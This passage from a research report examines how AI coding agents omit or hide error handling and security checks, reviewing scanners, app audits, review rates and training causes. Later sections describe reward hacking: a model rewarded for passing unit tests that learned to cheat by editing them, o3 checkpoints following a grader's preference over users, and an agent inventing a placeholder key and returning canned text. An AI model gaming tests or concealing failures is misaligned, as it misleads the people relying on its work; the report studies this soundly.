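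Parris matched the code on language and size but acknowledges that he did not match on domain, framework or role, which affect how errors should be handled. A web server needs a broad handler near the top so that one bad request doesn't stop the whole program, whereas a library should usually pass its exceptions to its caller. If agents write more web applications and people write more libraries, the agents' files will contain more broad handlers even if both handle errors correctly.

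Mislabelled code probably works against his conclusion. A file in an agent's pull request may be mostly older human code, and some "human" files may contain undeclared AI code.

Parris also formed the hypothesis, wrote the rules and ran the comparison himself. Rules drawn from faults in AI code will tend to miss faults that are typical of people. He does not report checking how many of the findings a human reviewer would confirm. The scanner is public, so others could do that with fairly little effort, and they would learn more from it than from another large scan. Even so, the excess of swallowed exceptions in both studies is some evidence that agents hide errors more often than people do, although the size of the excess is much less certain.

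### When a model passes what the scanner failed

Parris also gave some of the company code to a language model, MiniMax-M2, and asked it to apply the same checks. On three single files, where the model could read everything, the results were:

| File | Checks failed by the scanner | Of those, passed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| critic_infrastructure.py | 7 | 2 |
| deliberation.py | 7 | 7 |
| startup.py | 8 | 8 |

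He concludes that models suppress failures when they review code as well as when they write it. He writes in his summary that the model reported one finding for every 44 from the scanner. That figure seems to come from a single folder of 28 files, where the model reported 5 findings and the scanner reported 222. In the run on the whole repository, the model reported nothing, but the prompt had been cut short.

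A disagreement between two judges doesn't show which of them is wrong. Consider these two pieces of code:

```python
try:
    send_usage_statistics()
except Exception:
    log.warning("statistics not sent")

try:
    save_payment(order)
except Exception:
    log.warning("payment not saved")
```

The two handlers have the same structure, so a rule about broad handlers should flag both. The first is fine, because a shop should keep selling when its usage statistics fail to send, but the second may lose a customer's payment. A reviewer has to know what the functions do to tell them apart, and a language model can often work that out from names and comments. The model is too lenient if it passes both, but if it passes only the first, the scanner's warning about that handler was a false alarm.

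Parris's comparison can't distinguish the two cases, because no human decided which findings were real faults. The model may well have been too lenient, since it passed every check in two of the three files, which is suspicious. But its results matched the scanner's on five of seven checks in the third file, so it didn't pass everything. The same doubt applies to the main study. If many AIRA findings are harmless handlers like the first one here, the AI files may contain more error handling that looks bad but no more real faults.

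### Many handlers and a missing check

The complaint that agents omit safety paths and the complaint that they handle too many errors can both be true of one short function. This one returns a report that a visitor to a website has asked for by name:

```python
def read_report(name):
    if not name:
        return ""
    try:
        with open("reports/" + name) as f:
            return f.read()
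    except FileNotFoundError:
        log.warning("report not found")
        return ""
    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not read report")
        return ""
```

The function will return a file from outside the reports folder if a visitor asks for "../accounts.txt", where the two dots mean the folder above. The file exists and the program is allowed to read it, so Python raises no error and neither of the function's two handlers runs. Most reviewers would still call the function careful, because it has those handlers and checks for an empty name.

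A handler can only respond to a failure that something else has signalled. Reading the wrong person's file, skipping a login or accepting a stolen cookie raises no exception unless the programmer writes a check that raises one. Extra handlers therefore can't make up for a missing check, however many an agent adds. A shorter version has no try block and is safer, given that REPORTS holds the full path of the reports folder:

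```python
def read_report(name):
    path = (REPORTS / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise PermissionError(name)
    return path.read_text()
```

The shorter version finds the requested file's actual location and rejects anything outside the folder. If the report doesn't exist, the caller gets an exception and can show a proper message. With the longer version, the caller can't tell a missing report from a blank one.

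Error handlers can also defeat a check that is present. A permission check fails open if a catch-all handler around it grants access on any error, yet a test that triggers no errors would still pass.

Agents sometimes add useless precautions while leaving real vulnerabilities in place. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorted 170 confirmed security failures that had gone unnoticed in agents' work. The largest category was omission, and in its most common form agents renamed variables or added length checks but left the dangerous call unchanged. Such changes look like security fixes to someone skimming the code. All 170 cases were failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents do this.

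The two complaints also rest on different methods. AIRA, like other static analysers, mostly evaluates handlers that are present in the code, while the hidden attacks in the security benchmarks expose missing checks regardless of the handlers around them. An agent can do badly on both, and a model that wrote fewer handlers would score better with AIRA even if it added none of the missing checks.

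Anthropic's sample prompt sensibly tells Claude to trust internal code and to validate only at the boundaries of a system, where users' input and replies from other services come in. But a boundary can be hard to recognise. The function in LocalAI that fetched any file a client named was a helper deep inside the program, and nothing in its first line showed that the address came from outside the system. An agent that treated the helper as internal code could follow the rule and still leave out the check on the address.

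## Audits, pull-request reviews and what survives them

Scanners and benchmarks mostly judge code one function or file at a time, but some failures appear only when a person uses the finished application. In January 2026, Columbia University's DAPLab reported on more than 15 applications that its researchers had built with the coding tools Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit. The researchers asked for one feature after another, as an ordinary customer would, and noted everything that went wrong, from misplaced buttons to crashes. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns, one of which is exception and error handling.

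Most of the problems described under that heading are hidden errors. The agents wrote just enough error handling to keep an app from crashing, but users saw no message when something failed. In a journal app, for instance, a user clicks a button to get an AI summary of an entry, and the request fails. The agent's code catches the error and writes it to the browser's developer console, but the screen stays on "Generating…" indefinitely. Whether this counts as a swallowed exception depends on who was supposed to see the error. A professional programmer would find it in the console, but people who build apps without reading code seldom look there.

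In another journal example, the agent made up a placeholder key for the AI service instead of asking for a real one. The request failed, and the user got a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day" instead of a summary. DAPLab classifies this as a problem with external services, but it is also the kind of canned answer that Goedecke complained about. The lab doesn't report how often each of its nine patterns occurred, and no human programmers built the same apps for comparison. The tests date from November 2025, and two of the tools used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

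### Security audits of finished apps

DryRun Security, which sells an AI code reviewer, released its *Agentic Coding Security Report* in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, three agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each built a web app for tracking children's allergies and a multiplayer racing game. They worked from product descriptions that gave no security guidance. The agents submitted their features in 30 pull requests, and DryRun's reviewer found at least one vulnerability in 26 of them (87%).

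The report's other headline figure, 143 security issues, probably counts some flaws more than once. It comes from 38 scans, which fits 30 scans of pull requests, two of the starting code and six of the finished apps. The scans of the starting and finished code give a better idea of what the agents left behind:

| Application | Issues at the start | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
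| Allergy tracker | 9 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The six finished apps had 53 issues in total, 26 more than the code they started from. TechIntelPro (2026) led with the finding that Claude left the most high-severity flaws, but each agent seems to have built each app only once, so the ranking could easily change on a second try.

The most telling flaw concerns rate limits. A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, and without one an attacker can try thousands of passwords on the same account (a "brute-force" attack). Every codebase in the study contained a rate limiter, and no agent had connected it to the application. In JavaScript, the mistake would look something like this:

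```javascript
const loginLimit = rateLimit({ windowMs: 60000, max: 5 });

app.post("/login", login);               // the limiter never runs
app.post("/login", loginLimit, login);   // at most 5 tries a minute
```

A server needs only one of the two login lines, and only the lower one is protected. Someone who searched the project for a rate limiter would find one and might stop looking. The agents made a similar mistake in all three games that used WebSockets, which are connections that stay open for live play. They wrote a correct login check for ordinary web requests but never attached it to the WebSocket.

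The games also had a dangerous fallback for the secret key that signs players' login tokens. If nobody had configured a key, the agents' code used a fixed one written in the source, and anyone who knows that key can forge a login. A server that fails closed would refuse to start until somebody supplied a real key.

DryRun has an interest in these results because it argues that its own product catches such flaws and that pattern-matching scanners miss them. The results also rest on that product's assessments alone. However, it is easy to confirm from the code that a limiter is never called, so subjective disputes about severity matter less for this finding than for the totals.

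A smaller audit from the following month had similar results. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 build the same web app in 12 sessions, again without specifying the security settings, and ran 33 attacks on the results. Vaughan (2026), in *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make*, reports from their audit that neither agent volunteered rate limiting in any session. Both agents stored passwords with respectable scrambling methods, but both let users choose a password one character long. Scrambling is standard in login code, whereas somebody has to think of setting a minimum length. This resembles the division that Wu and colleagues found in LSCBench. Ong and Vikati add that their overall scores mostly reflected the web framework rather than the choice of agent.

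In May 2026, the security consultancy IOActive tested a far larger and shallower sample. For its report *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, Flood (2026) sent 730 everyday coding requests that never mentioned security to 27 set-ups, most of them models running without an agent. Automated detectors gave each answer two points if it looked secure, one if it was partly protected and none if it was vulnerable. The set-ups averaged 58.9% of the available points, and 31.6% of the answers got none. The report's introduction instead gives 58.1% and 34.3%, so these figures are approximate.

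The ranking is also odd. StarCoder2, a small and fairly old open model, came fourth with 62.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (55.9%), probably because the score doesn't measure whether the code works, which favours answers that attempt little. GPT-5.4 rose to 78.7% inside the Codex app, and Claude Opus 4.6 to 63.4% inside Claude Code, so tests of bare models may make agents look worse than they are.

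### CodeRabbit's 470 pull requests

None of these audits included human programmers. CodeRabbit, another company that sells AI code review, compared AI and human work in 470 open-source pull requests. In *Our new report* (2025), the 320 pull requests with AI involvement averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the 150 treated as human. The company says gaps in error handling and exception paths were nearly twice as common in the AI group.

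Stack Overflow's widely read article *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* gives the opposite result, saying that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors" as human ones. CodeRabbit also sponsored and wrote this article, which covers the same study, so one of the company's two versions must be wrong.

Stack Overflow's article mistakenly says CodeRabbit's study found that AI code checks for errors more often. CodeRabbit's own announcement says that AI code "often omits null checks", along with early returns and other guards. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that gaps in error and exception handling "nearly doubled", and ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* also reports omitted checks. Even in the Stack Overflow article, the sentence appears in a list of alarming problems, where extra checking would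 make no sense. The article also says CodeRabbit scanned 470 repositories, when it scanned 470 pull requests.

CodeRabbit's claim is weaker than it sounds, because the issues came from automated review and were sorted by the company's own categories. According to OpenAI, whose models CodeRabbit uses, CodeRabbit's reviewer copies the project, gathers context such as the code's history and the output of simpler checkers, and has several language models comment on the change. If the study used that reviewer, "nearly twice as common" means that the models flagged error-handling problems nearly twice as often. As with Parris's scanner, nobody reports how many of the flagged problems a programmer would accept as real.

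The severity figures suggest that the reviewer flags issues too readily. Help Net Security gives 240 critical issues per 100 human pull requests, which would mean that an ordinary human change to an open-source project contains more than two critical faults. That is hard to believe. The figures also don't support CodeRabbit's statement that severity "escalates" with AI. Critical issues made up a smaller share of all issues in the AI group (31%) than in the human group (37%), so the AI changes had more critical issues only because they had more issues overall.

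CodeRabbit labeled pull requests as AI-written if they had signs such as commit messages or files left by AI coding tools, and assumed the rest were human. Some of those surely weren't, which would narrow the measured gap. But the company also counted issues per pull request rather than per line, which would widen the gap if the AI changes were longer.

CodeRabbit's margins of error are probably also too narrow, because it calculated them with a Poisson model, which treats issues as independent events at a steady rate. With an average of 10.83 issues per pull request, such a model would put about 90% of pull requests at 15 issues or fewer, but the actual 90th percentile was 26.

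Even taken at face value, the result doesn't suggest that faults are concentrated in safety paths. On these numbers, AI changes had more faults of nearly every kind. The ratio for error handling was nearly 2, only slightly above the overall ratio of 1.7 and well below the ratio for readability, which was more than 3.

### Who reads the changes

A missing check does no harm if a reviewer catches it before the change is merged. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, slightly more than for people's. Other AI tools were the only reviewers for 57.6% of those. A person took part in the remaining 42%, so about 30% of all the agents' pull requests had a recorded human review. The real figure may be higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving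 a comment.

AI tools were the only reviewers for 52.9% of the reviewed pull requests written by people, not much lower than the share for agents' pull requests. Human reviewers' comments differed more. On agents' changes, 25.9% of these comments were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% on people's changes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review was more common in projects devoted to AI research. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and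 later fell below 30%.

### Fixes and bugs after merging

Two studies compared what happened to agents' and people's changes after merging, and reached different conclusions. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one. A candidate had to be a fix, arrive within 30 days and change at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers judged a sample of candidates, and a language model judged the rest. When they checked the model's work, 90% of the pairs it had labelled direct fixes were labelled correctly.

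Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Most changes in both groups needed no fix that anyone noticed within a month. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, so maintainers did not have to write most of them.

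In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found no higher rate of bug-introducing commits among agents than among people. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, drawn from the same Python projects and stages of development. The agents' rate was lower in all four stages, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, and tiny even there.

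Their method has a blind spot that matters a great deal for missing checks. It searches for commits with words such as "fix" or "crash" in their messages, then uses an algorithm called SZZ to trace the repaired lines back to the commit that last changed them. That earlier commit gets the blame. Consider this fix, in which the plus signs mark new lines:

```diff
 def total(order):
+    if order.items is None:
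+        raise ValueError("order has no item list")
     return sum(item.price for item in order.items)
```

When a fix only adds a missing check, it changes no existing line, so the standard version of SZZ has nothing to trace and can't identify who left out the check. A study that uses it will mostly count mistakes in existing code and miss many omissions. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues only required the fix to touch the same file, so they could have counted this case.

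Other differences may also explain the disagreement. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people mostly gave agents routine work such as documentation, dependency updates and tests, and documentation changes rarely cause crashes. The researchers matched the groups by project and stage but not by type of task. In the other study, people who worked with agents may have merged early and repaired later, while people who wrote code themselves may have finished it first. That would produce more follow-up fixes without more bugs. Neither study sorted the faults by kind, so the higher rate of fixes can't be attributed to missing error handling.

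### How long the faults stay

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) report in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* that 22.7% of the issues agents introduce survive, a figure other papers often repeat. They collected 302,600 commits by five AI assistants from 6,299 public projects and ran static analysis on each file before and after each commit. They counted an issue as introduced if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such issues, from about 9% of the commits.

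Broad exception handling was the most common issue, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of the issues in Python. In one case, Claude Code wrote code for ArchiveBox, a popular tool for saving web pages, that loads a data file and ignores any error. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people write fewer handlers like this. The assistants' commits removed slightly more untidy code than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

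Liu and colleagues then checked whether each issue was still in the project's latest version. Of the 464,900 they could follow, 105,364 were.

| Time since the commit | Issues followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |

The share of issues still present is about the same after nine months as after three. If maintainers were steadily working through them, it would be lower at nine months. Most issues that disappear seem to do so early.

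Some of the early disappearances may not be repairs, because an issue also counts as gone if someone deletes or rewrites the file. The researchers also searched every branch of each project, including drafts that may never have been merged into the main version, and issues in an abandoned draft would look as if somebody had removed them. The surviving share in code that people use could therefore be well above 22.7%. That figure covers all kinds of issue, 89.3% of which concern tidiness, and there is no separate figure for error handling.

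The empty handler in ArchiveBox was removed within hours, in a commit that cites comments from an automated reviewer. In December 2024, the agent Devin added a web request without a timeout to another project, and the request still had no timeout when Liu and colleagues checked in 2026. A missing timeout is easier to overlook than an empty handler, which is visible in the code.

### Twice as much code

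Most of the comparisons with people concern the quality of a given amount of code. Agents also change the amount, and a simple product shows why that matters:

```
faults in use = lines written × faults per line × share that survive review
```

Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a year with five faults per thousand lines, and review misses a fifth of the faults. These numbers are invented, but the proportions hold for any others.

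| Situation | Lines | Faults per 1,000 lines | Share surviving | Faults in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100,000 | 5 | 20% | 100 |
| Twice the code, same quality | 200,000 | 5 | 20% | 200 |
| Twice the code, a quarter fewer faults per line | 200,000 | 3.75 | 20% | 150 |
| Twice the code, same quality, overloaded reviewers | 200,000 | 5 | 30% | 300 |

If quality stays the same, doubling the amount of code doubles the number of faults. A quarter fewer faults per line, roughly AI code's advantage in overall CodeQL alerts, wouldn't make up for the extra code. To keep the total at 100, agents would have to halve the faults per line, or reviewers would have to let through half as many.

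*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The added pull requests were also larger, so the amount of code grew faster than the number of pull requests.

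The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat. That is good news about the agents' code, but it matches the second row of the table, where a constant share and twice as many changes produce twice as many reverted changes. Reverts are a poor measure of missing error handling, because developers usually revert a change when it breaks something they can see, while a missing error path can go unnoticed until a disk fills up or a service goes down. The company's output doubled only at the end of the study, so much of the new code had had little time to fail.

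There are signs that the share of faults surviving review, the last factor in the product, could rise. Each reviewer at the company had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. The flat revert rate doesn't show that human reviewers were missing more faults, but it may be the wrong measure.

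Figures on production failures are much worse. *Agentic Code Review*, by Osmani, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. CodeRabbit's announcement cites a report that found a smaller rise in incidents per pull request, 23.5%, along with a 20% rise in pull requests per author. Together, those increases amount to 48% more incidents per author.

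These numbers are hard to reconcile with the flat revert rate that He and colleagues found. Companies define incidents differently, and teams that adopt AI quickly may be changing much else at the same time. He and colleagues had better data because they compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, but their data came from a single company that was unusually well prepared for it. Incident counts do, however, include slow failures that reverts miss.

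Doubling the number of faults doesn't necessarily double the harm, because some of the new code adds features that few people use, and each feature may be as reliable as before. The total number of faults matters more to engineers who respond to every outage and to anyone defending a system that an attacker can breach through one missing check.

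## Why models omit or hide error handling, and what changes it

Research on AI-written code offers four main explanations for poor error handling. They can all be partly true, but they lead to different remedies.

| Explanation | Why the error path suffers | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Example code mostly shows the happy path | Better examples, in training or in the project |
| Unstated requests | The user never asked for safety | Asking for it |
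| Training rewards | The tests used in training seldom make anything fail | Training tests that do |
| Missing knowledge | The model lacks facts about the library, the caller or the owner's wishes | Supplying the facts |

Models clearly imitate the code they see. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code less than half as often when similar code in the project lacked the needed check. But imitation doesn't easily explain why GPT-5 hid the missing column that GPT-4 usually reported, since both models presumably learned from similar human code. Later training more likely caused that change.

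### What a reward for passing tests favours

After a model has learned to predict text and code, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from Alibaba, describes scoring programs by running unit tests, which are short automated checks of the code's behavior.

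Other models wrote those tests, and the developers kept the candidates that had the most agreement. This may have removed some tests of error paths, because correct programs can differ in whether they raise an exception or return an empty value. The training also included requests for secure code, so it rewarded more than ordinary function.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a reward can favor hiding an error. A program must look up an exchange rate, and it earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The lookup fails in 10% of attempts, perhaps because the test machine has no internet connection or the model misspelled a name. In those cases, a program that stops with an error fails the tests, while one that returns a default rate of 1.0 passes half the time, because some tests don't depend on the exact rate.

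```
stops with an error:  0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0   = 0.90
returns a default:    0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95
```

A careful program would report what went wrong and then stop. If the extra code has a 1% chance of breaking something, the program's expected reward is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, slightly less than the 0.90 for a program that doesn't handle the error. The careful program has the higher expected reward if one task in five also has a test that makes the lookup fail and requires a clear report, because only the careful program can pass that test.

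| When the lookup fails, the program | Expected reward, failure never tested | Expected reward, failure tested in one task in five |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| Reports the error and stops | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Returns a default | 0.950 | 0.760 |

The same reward can therefore lead models both to omit error handling and to hide errors. Handling an untested failure earns no reward, which favours leaving the handling out, while hiding a failure that would otherwise crash the program earns some. With these numbers, the careful program earns more reward on average once about 6% of tasks test the failure.

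Unit tests don't explain the needless guards in newer models' code, though, because a check that can never fire doesn't change any test result. Human or model graders who read the code might reward such checks because they look careful.

### Parris's hypothesis

Parris, who built the AIRA scanner, calls his version of this idea the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis". A human rater sees a crash as an obvious failure but may give a decent score to a program that returns a wrong or degraded answer. He argues that over many ratings, a model learns to write code that appears to work under the conditions a rater is likely to try. He adds that simple automatic tests may have the same effect.

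Parris's comparison of AI and human files can't test this, because it measures how often finished code hides errors, not why. As one next step, he suggests giving the same programming tasks to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to a version trained on human feedback. If the base model swallowed just as many exceptions, feedback would not be the cause. A model trained only on test results would be a useful third case, since his argument covers both kinds of reward and they may have different effects.

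### Error handling as a style that graders prefer

There is some direct evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model's error-handling style depend on what it believes a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied three choices of Python style. One was whether to catch exceptions and return a fallback or write code that fails immediately, and the other two concerned loops and quotation marks.

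They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents said that the automatic grader rewards catching exceptions while users prefer code that fails fast. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The documents never described how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often they caught exceptions:

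```
gap = log-odds(catching, if the grader wants it and users don't)
    − log-odds(catching, if users want it and the grader doesn't)
```

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the copies caught exceptions in 70% and 40% of programs, the gap in log-odds would be 0.85 − (−0.41), or about 1.25. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over the three styles and 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less.

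The rise was least certain in the setting most relevant to this report, 133 programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. There, the probability that the gap had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on the opponent. The main o3 results also average the three styles, so quotation marks count as much as error handling.

A second experiment has separate results for error handling. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded the open model gpt-oss-120b for passing unit tests until it learned to cheat by editing them. On short Python tasks, the cheating version followed the grader's supposed preference much more closely than the original did in all three styles. For loops, the average difference between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

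These results support one step in the reward explanation, that training on test results can make a model adjust its error handling to suit a grader. They don't show which style real graders reward, because the researchers invented the preferences. The explanation also doesn't require a model to think about graders, since hiding errors can become a habit if the attempts that did it scored higher.

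### More specific prompts

If models omitted error handling only because prompts didn't mention it, asking for it would solve the problem. In the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, Ren and colleagues tried prompts with four levels of detail on the same 92 Java exercises.

| Prompt | Incomplete | Wrong | Misused try-catch | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 81 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Also mentions possible exceptions | 35 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
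| Names the exceptions | 4 | 0 | 41 | 47 |
| Names the exceptions and their causes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

The 89 good answers in the last row show that ChatGPT could write the checks, but not that it could work out which ones were needed. In their example prompt, the researchers told ChatGPT to check whether the position was outside the list and, if so, to throw a particular exception. That instruction is nearly the finished code in English, and it came from the same documentation they used for grading. Given only an exception's name, ChatGPT often wrapped the code in a try block instead of checking for the cause.

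Some of the wrong answers in the second row were also harmless. In the paper's example, ChatGPT caught a general "index out of bounds" exception, which also covers the narrower array exception listed in the documentation.

To automate the detailed prompts, Ren and colleagues collected 19,057 exceptions and their causes from the documentation of 11,477 Java operations. Their tool has ChatGPT look for unhandled exceptions in its own code and rewrite it until none remain. On 3,079 tasks, 90.35% of the programs reached that point within ten rounds. Automatically generated tests found 18 fewer runtime bugs in a sample. The tool can't repair unhandled exceptions that the documentation omits, which caused the three incomplete answers in the last row. For instance, Java's page for splitting a string didn't mention that a null value causes an exception.

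Li and colleagues, who compared Java code written by small models and by humans, also tried a general prompt that asked for input validation, bounds checks and error handling. Across five models, the average number of conditions per function changed by −0.07 to +0.32, so some models barely responded. The prompt also told the models to avoid throwing exceptions if possible, which is close to telling them to hide errors.

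Newer models respond much better to general prompts, as the security reminder in LSCBench showed. Old and small models did poorly with such prompts partly because they were weak, so their results are a poor guide to what current agents need.

### Forcing the model to write "if"

The repair method from Li and colleagues, RobGen, builds on their finding that "if" often ranks high where a check is missing. A model gives every possible next word a score and, in this set-up, always picks the highest. When "if" ranks second or third, RobGen raises its score:

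```
new score = old score + step × (rank − 1)
```

The step was between 1.6 and 2.3 for the four models in the original study, large enough to put "if" first in most such places. A second tool works on finished functions. If the first line contains no check, the tool inserts "if" there and has the model fill in the rest.

The first tool improved the researchers' score, which only counts conditions. With the smaller DeepSeek-Coder, the share of functions that scored below the human version fell from 56.5% to 35.7%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, the tool raised the average from 1.97 conditions per function to 5.40, compared with 2.03 in the human code, but most of the new conditions were ones that the original developers hadn't thought necessary. The share of the human conditions that the model also wrote rose only from 42% to 50%.

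With the first tool, the larger DeepSeek-Coder passed every test in 47.8% of tasks, up from 45.7%, but the smaller Qwen model's rate fell from 39.1% to 37.0%.

This weakens the researchers' suggestion that the models recognise where a check belongs. If they did, pushing them to write "if" should have restored more of the missing checks. A habit of starting Java functions with "if", learned by imitation, fits the results at least as well.

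### Tests that require an exception

A test can also show a model what should happen on an error. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* removed the exception code from 304 Java methods in 75 projects and had models restore it. Each model received the method and the developers' tests, which fail unless the code throws the right exception. A tool called ExCoder could add five other kinds of information. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where a pass means that one attempt satisfied all the developers' tests.

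| Information given | Passed |
|---|---|
| Method and exception tests only | 73.4% |
| Plus lines run by the exception tests | 72.1% |
| Plus exceptions raised during those tests | 72.5% |
| Plus tests of normal behaviour | 73.1% |
| Plus how to construct the exception | 78.3% |
| Plus names of available methods and variables | 81.5% |
| All five | 85.9% |

The useful facts were simple ones, such as variable names and what is needed to create an exception. Adding only information about how the program behaves made no difference. GPT-5 Mini, a stronger model, rose from 82.7% to 95.0% when given all the information.

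Missing knowledge therefore causes failures, but mostly ones that coding agents can fix themselves. An agent can open the other files to read the names, compile its code, and run the tests. Given error messages and up to four chances to repair its work, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 83.8% without the extra information and 96.0% with it.

Only 79.0% of the repaired methods also passed a set of automatically generated tests, about 77 per method, that the model hadn't been given. A method could pass a developer's test by rejecting the value −1, for example, but fail the generated tests because the original code rejected every negative number. The generated tests check for the original code's behavior, which isn't always what its developers wanted, so the true failure rate may be lower. But the manual inspection confirmed that some of the code checked for the wrong thing.

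When the error path affected the score, both models usually wrote working exception code, even without the extra information. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would think of the exception by itself, because the tests indicate that one is needed.

### Training for requirements that nobody states

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed how models are trained. They first compared how GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B had worked on SusVibes tasks for which both had produced working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the relevant security risk or test for it, and it tended to stop once the feature worked.

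Some of these habits were more closely linked to secure code than others. Across tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage in security had a correlation of 0.50 with its advantage in planning, but only 0.19 with its advantage in testing. The correlation was highest, at 0.65, for writing a protection against the flaw in question, but writing that protection is close to the definition of success.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen on 1,648 examples of four tasks: writing features from ordinary requests, writing features with the security risk spelled out, working out a feature's unstated security requirements, and writing tests for those requirements. Two large models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.7, supplied the material for the examples, so Qwen was partly imitating stronger models.

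After that came one of two further stages. In the hint-guided version, a copy of the model saw hints about the likely flaw, and the version without hints learned to predict the same words. The other version used reinforcement learning with a reward of 0.5 for code that worked and 1 for code that was also secure. Failed attempts scored below zero. Each attempt's reward became an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

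```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

The model made eight attempts at each task. Suppose all eight work and two are also secure. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so the secure attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If the reward depended only on whether the code worked, all eight would score the same, and the model would learn nothing from the two secure ones.

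The table gives results on tasks held back from training. PatchEval-Gen asks for features in existing projects, and AutoBaxBench asks for new web applications.

| Training | PatchEval-Gen: functional | PatchEval-Gen: functional and secure | AutoBaxBench: functional | AutoBaxBench: functional and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Secure solutions only | 62.0% | 9.3% | 48.1% | 27.9% |
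| Mixed coding examples | 54.7% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
| Four tasks | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| Four tasks, then rewards | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| Four tasks, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

Training the model to copy secure solutions made its code work more often in both settings, but in existing projects fewer of its solutions were secure. Adding practice in planning and testing helped more than adding a similar number of plain coding examples. These results are evidence against a simple form of the imitation explanation, in which good examples would be enough to make a model write secure code.

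The gains were also much larger for new applications than for existing projects. The secure share of working code rose from 55% to about 67% on AutoBaxBench, but from 23% to at most 26% on PatchEval-Gen, a difference of only a few solutions. The model may have imitated the insecure code around the gap, as other agents have done.

The training partly carried over to types of flaw it hadn't covered. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving such flaws, the share that the hint-guided model solved with working, secure code rose from 7.7% to 19.2%, though half of its working code was still vulnerable. General ability didn't suffer, as all the SecureVibe models improved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in real projects, by up to 4.1 points.

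The rewards worked best where the model already succeeded occasionally. On BaxBench, they brought larger gains over the four tasks alone than the hints did in exception handling, injection and access control. The hints helped more with file uploads, because no training attempt at such a task had been both functional and secure, so there was nothing for the rewards to reinforce.

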